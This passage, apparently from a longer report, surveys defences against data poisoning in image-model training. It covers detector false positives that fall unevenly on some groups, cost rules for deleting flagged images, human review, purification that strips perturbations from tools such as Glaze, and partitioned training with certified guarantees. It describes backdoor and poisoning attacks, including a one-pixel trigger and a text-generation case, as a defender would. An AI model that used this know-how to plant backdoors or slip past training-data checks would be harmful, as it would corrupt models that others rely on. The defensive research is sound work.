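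The choice of network may affect how many rare images a detector flags. Feldman and Zhang found that once a network has trained on a memorised image, its features for that image lie close to those of other images in the class. A detector that uses features from a network trained on the suspect set may therefore leave many rare images unflagged. TraceGuard and CLIP scores use networks trained on other data, so the features of rare images may still lie far from those of the rest of their class. Nobody seems to have compared how many rare images the two approaches flag.

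### Whose images a filter removes

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined what the CLIP filter removes from DataComp, where it kept 3.84 million of 12.8 million image-caption pairs. DataComp has no information about the people in its pictures, so they used face-analysis software, words in the captions and website locations to estimate which groups lost the most.

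In a sample of about 11,000 pictures with a single face, the software classified 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. The share of faces that the filter kept was only 3.8 percentage points higher for male faces, but this was enough to widen the gap. Hong and colleagues call this *exclusion amplification*, because a group that was already under-represented lost a larger share of its pictures.

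They found similar patterns elsewhere:

- Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words.
- The filter kept 48% of pairs with English captions, compared with 30% of all pairs. Western European languages came next.
- Websites in Western countries generally did better than others, and stock photo sites did best of all.

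The filter did not always favour the larger group. When the researchers sorted faces by the racial groups CLIP associates them with, the filter removed Asian faces at the highest rate, followed by White, Latino and Black faces.

Hong and colleagues are cautious about the cause of the uneven losses, because face-analysis software makes more mistakes for some groups than for others and some websites may write better captions. They also studied a quality filter that removes 70% of the data. A poison detector that removes 5% would do less damage overall, but its losses could be just as uneven. People also use the CLIP score to look for poison, and TraceGuard's losses of 6% to 41%, depending on the source, show that its false positives can also concentrate in one part of a collection.

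A low overall false positive rate can hide heavy losses in a small group of images. If a group makes up 1% of the clean images in a collection and a detector removes 40% of that group, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. To notice such losses, a trainer has to measure the rate separately for each source, language and type of picture, with enough clean test images of each for the rule of three to give a useful bound.

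### When to delete an image

A trainer has to weigh the loss of a clean image against the harm of keeping a poisoned one. Let L be the cost of losing a clean image, H the harm done by keeping a poisoned one, and p the probability that a particular image is poisoned. Deleting the image makes sense if

pH > (1 − p)L, or H/L > (1 − p)/p

In the 400-million-image example, the probability p that a flagged image is poisoned is 0.18%, so deleting it is worthwhile only if keeping a poisoned image does at least 549 times as much harm as losing a clean one.

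If the detector gives each image a likelihood ratio, the trainer can set a threshold directly. The rule is then to delete the image if

likelihood ratio > (L/H) × (1 − π)/π

If 0.01% of images are poisoned (π), the removal threshold is about 100 when keeping a poisoned image is 100 times as harmful as losing a clean one, and about 10 when it is 1,000 times as harmful. Losing a rare clean image does more harm (a larger L) than losing a near-duplicate, so the threshold should be higher for rare images.

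The share of poisoned images, π, can also differ between sources. If 1% of the images from recently sold web domains are poisoned, the same detector has a precision of 16% on those images instead of 0.18%. Such background information can help more than a better detector, although some of it is weak. For example, if 62% of all images fail a hash check, a failure raises the odds of poisoning by a factor of at most about 1.6.

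The simple rule treats H as the same for every poisoned image, but the results for ToxicTextCLIP show that it isn't. Deleting the first 91% of the poisons achieved almost nothing, and deleting the last 9% stopped the attack. It is more realistic to judge the whole deletion at once. If D is the damage from a successful attack, F is the number of clean images lost, and the deletion lowers the chance of success from q₀ to q₁, it is worthwhile if

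(q₀ − q₁)D > FL

Suppose that deleting 21.6 million clean images lowers an attack's chance of success from 60% to 10%. The deletion is then worthwhile only if a successful attack would do at least 43 million times as much harm as losing one clean image. This could easily be true of a backdoor in a medical system, and is probably false of an attack that makes an image generator draw cows instead of cars. If the deletion leaves enough poison for the attack to work, the trainer loses the clean images without reducing the risk. The 640 poisoned images that remain in the example may well be enough, since Carlini and colleagues needed only 1,000 in a collection of the same size.

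In practice the trainer has to guess D and both probabilities. L is easier to estimate because the trainer can train small models with and without the flagged images and compare their accuracy on ordinary tasks and on particular groups.

### Human review

People could review the flagged images before deleting them. At ten seconds per image, reviewing 21.6 million images would take about 60,000 hours, or 33 years of full-time work for one person, which a large company could afford to pay for.

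Reviewers cannot see most perturbations. If they did as badly as the 48 professional annotators described earlier, they would return about 34,000 of the 39,360 detected poisons to the training set. Review is still useful for catching false labels, which the annotators usually noticed, as well as visible triggers and odd captions.

Reviewing images in groups would be faster than reviewing them one at a time, and probably more effective. A reviewer who sees 798 nearly identical birthday cakes with the same caption can decide about all of them in a minute, but would find nothing wrong with a single cake viewed alone. Grouping would also make it easier to notice poisons that share a trigger or a phrase, but not poisons with no shared visible pattern, such as those made by gradient matching.

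Checking a small sample can also show whether the flags are worth investigating. At a precision of 0.18%, a random sample of 1,000 flagged images would contain about two poisoned ones on average, with a 16% chance of containing none.

### Purifying every image

A trainer who purifies every image doesn't need a detector and so has no false positives, but purification also changes every clean image. In the example, the trainer would alter 399.96 million clean images to weaken the perturbations in 40,000 others.

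The best evidence that purification works comes from attempts to imitate artists. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four methods against Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The simplest adds a little random noise to each picture. DiffPure passes the picture through an image-to-image model. Noisy upscaling, described earlier, uses a repair model that also enlarges the picture. The fourth method is more complicated and needs access to the inner workings of the image generator.

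Noisy upscaling came from a small change to a test Glaze's developers had already run. They had compressed pictures as JPEGs before enlarging them and found that Glaze's protection survived. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the enlarging model made the compression errors worse. The model had been trained on pictures with random noise, so they added random noise to the pictures instead of compressing them.

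For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, the researchers trained an image generator on 18 protected pictures. Most artists did not want to take part in a study of this kind, so the researchers paid online workers to compare the results with imitations based on unprotected pictures. They concluded that people could easily get past all three protection tools, and that the best imitations made from protected pictures were as good as those made from unprotected ones.

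The purified images no longer misled the model, and they kept enough detail for it to learn an artist's style. But the study did not test purification against backdoors or targeted poisons. Purification may leave a visible trigger such as a sticker in place, because the sticker looks like part of the scene. It also leaves captions unchanged, so it would not stop an attack like ToxicTextCLIP.

Two papers from 2026 make purification look even easier. Pleimling and colleagues used image-editing models, including the 12-billion-parameter FLUX and OpenAI's GPT Image 1, so anyone who can type a prompt can use their method. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* considers the common case in which someone computes a perturbation against one model and someone else later uses the image with a different one. As with detectors, the trainer can choose a purifier after the images are published.

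Stronger purification removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. Pleimling and colleagues warn that higher settings can change a person's face, so a caption naming the person may no longer be true. They processed all pictures at 512 by 512 pixels, so larger ones would lose detail. A trainer who purifies an artist's pictures instead of deleting them also overrides the artist's request not to use them.

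Purification takes considerable but not prohibitive computing time. At one second per image, purifying 400 million images would take almost 13 years on one graphics card, or under five days on 1,000 cards. Purifying only the 21.6 million flagged images would take 250 days on one card. This compromise makes false positives much less harmful, since a clean image loses some detail instead of being removed, but it does not affect the poisons that the detector missed.

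### Training on partitions

A trainer can also leave all the images in place and limit what any one of them can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that comes with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Assign each training image to one of k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on that image, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train a separate network on each group.
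3. To classify a new image, let the k networks vote.

Adding or removing one training image changes only one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose that 30 of 50 networks classify an image as a frog and 11 as an airplane. Nine added poisons can turn at most nine frog votes into airplane votes, which leaves the frog ahead by 21 to 20. In general, if n₁ networks vote for the winning class and n₂ for the runner-up, the answer is safe against

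(n₁ − n₂)/2

added or removed images, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. The guarantee holds for every possible attack, including ones that no detector could find. Altering an existing image counts as one removal and one addition, so nine changes cover only four altered images.

Splitting the training images into groups and having a separate network for each group vote lowers accuracy, because each network learns from only a fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 50 groups, at least half of the test images were safe against nine added or removed training images, but accuracy was 70.2%. Ordinary networks score about 95%, though some of that difference comes from the simple network that Levine and Feizi used. With 250 groups, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the guarantee covered only five changes, because the networks were so much less accurate that the votes were closer.

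Much less accuracy is lost when an attacker can change only labels, because every network can learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 groups, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, and at least half of the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. Levine and Feizi could not use this version against altered images because it assumes the images are unaltered. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the networks' inner workings to measure the worst case more precisely, but it also covers only changed labels.

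Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network scored 52.5%, compared with 35.9% for three groups and 18.3% for sixteen. Training took less time than for the single network because the researchers made each smaller network narrower, but classifying the test images with sixteen groups took about six to eight times as long.

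With k networks, the guarantee covers at most k/2 changes, even if all the networks agree. Protecting the 400-million-image collection against 40,000 added poisons would take at least 80,000 networks, each trained on about 5,000 images. If the attacker altered existing images instead, it would take at least 160,000 networks, each trained on about 2,500 images. Neither is a realistic way to train a modern image model.

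A much better defence than partitioned training may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partitioned training comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided that each network learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

In practice, partitions often stop far more poison than the guarantee covers. Wang and Feizi poisoned 1,281 training images with a backdoor triggered by a single black pixel. It succeeded 67.4% of the time against the single network and 0.35% of the time against sixteen groups, although the guarantee for sixteen groups covers at most eight changes. Each group had the same share of poisoned images as the full set, but too few of them for a network to learn such a faint trigger. With a large black square as the trigger, the attack succeeded 99% of the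 time in both cases. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a similar benefit for text. When attackers manipulated 10% of the training data, twenty voting models cut their success rate from 9–47% to at most 3%.

Partitioned training doesn't delete any images, but it makes rare ones less useful. A photograph that is the only one of its kind goes into one group and trains one network, which the others will usually outvote. The 774 CIFAR-100 test images that depended on a single training image are the kind this method would get wrong. Feldman and Zhang expect any technique that limits memorisation to reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups. This loss is inherent in the guarantee against a single poisoned image, which works by preventing any single image from deciding an answer.
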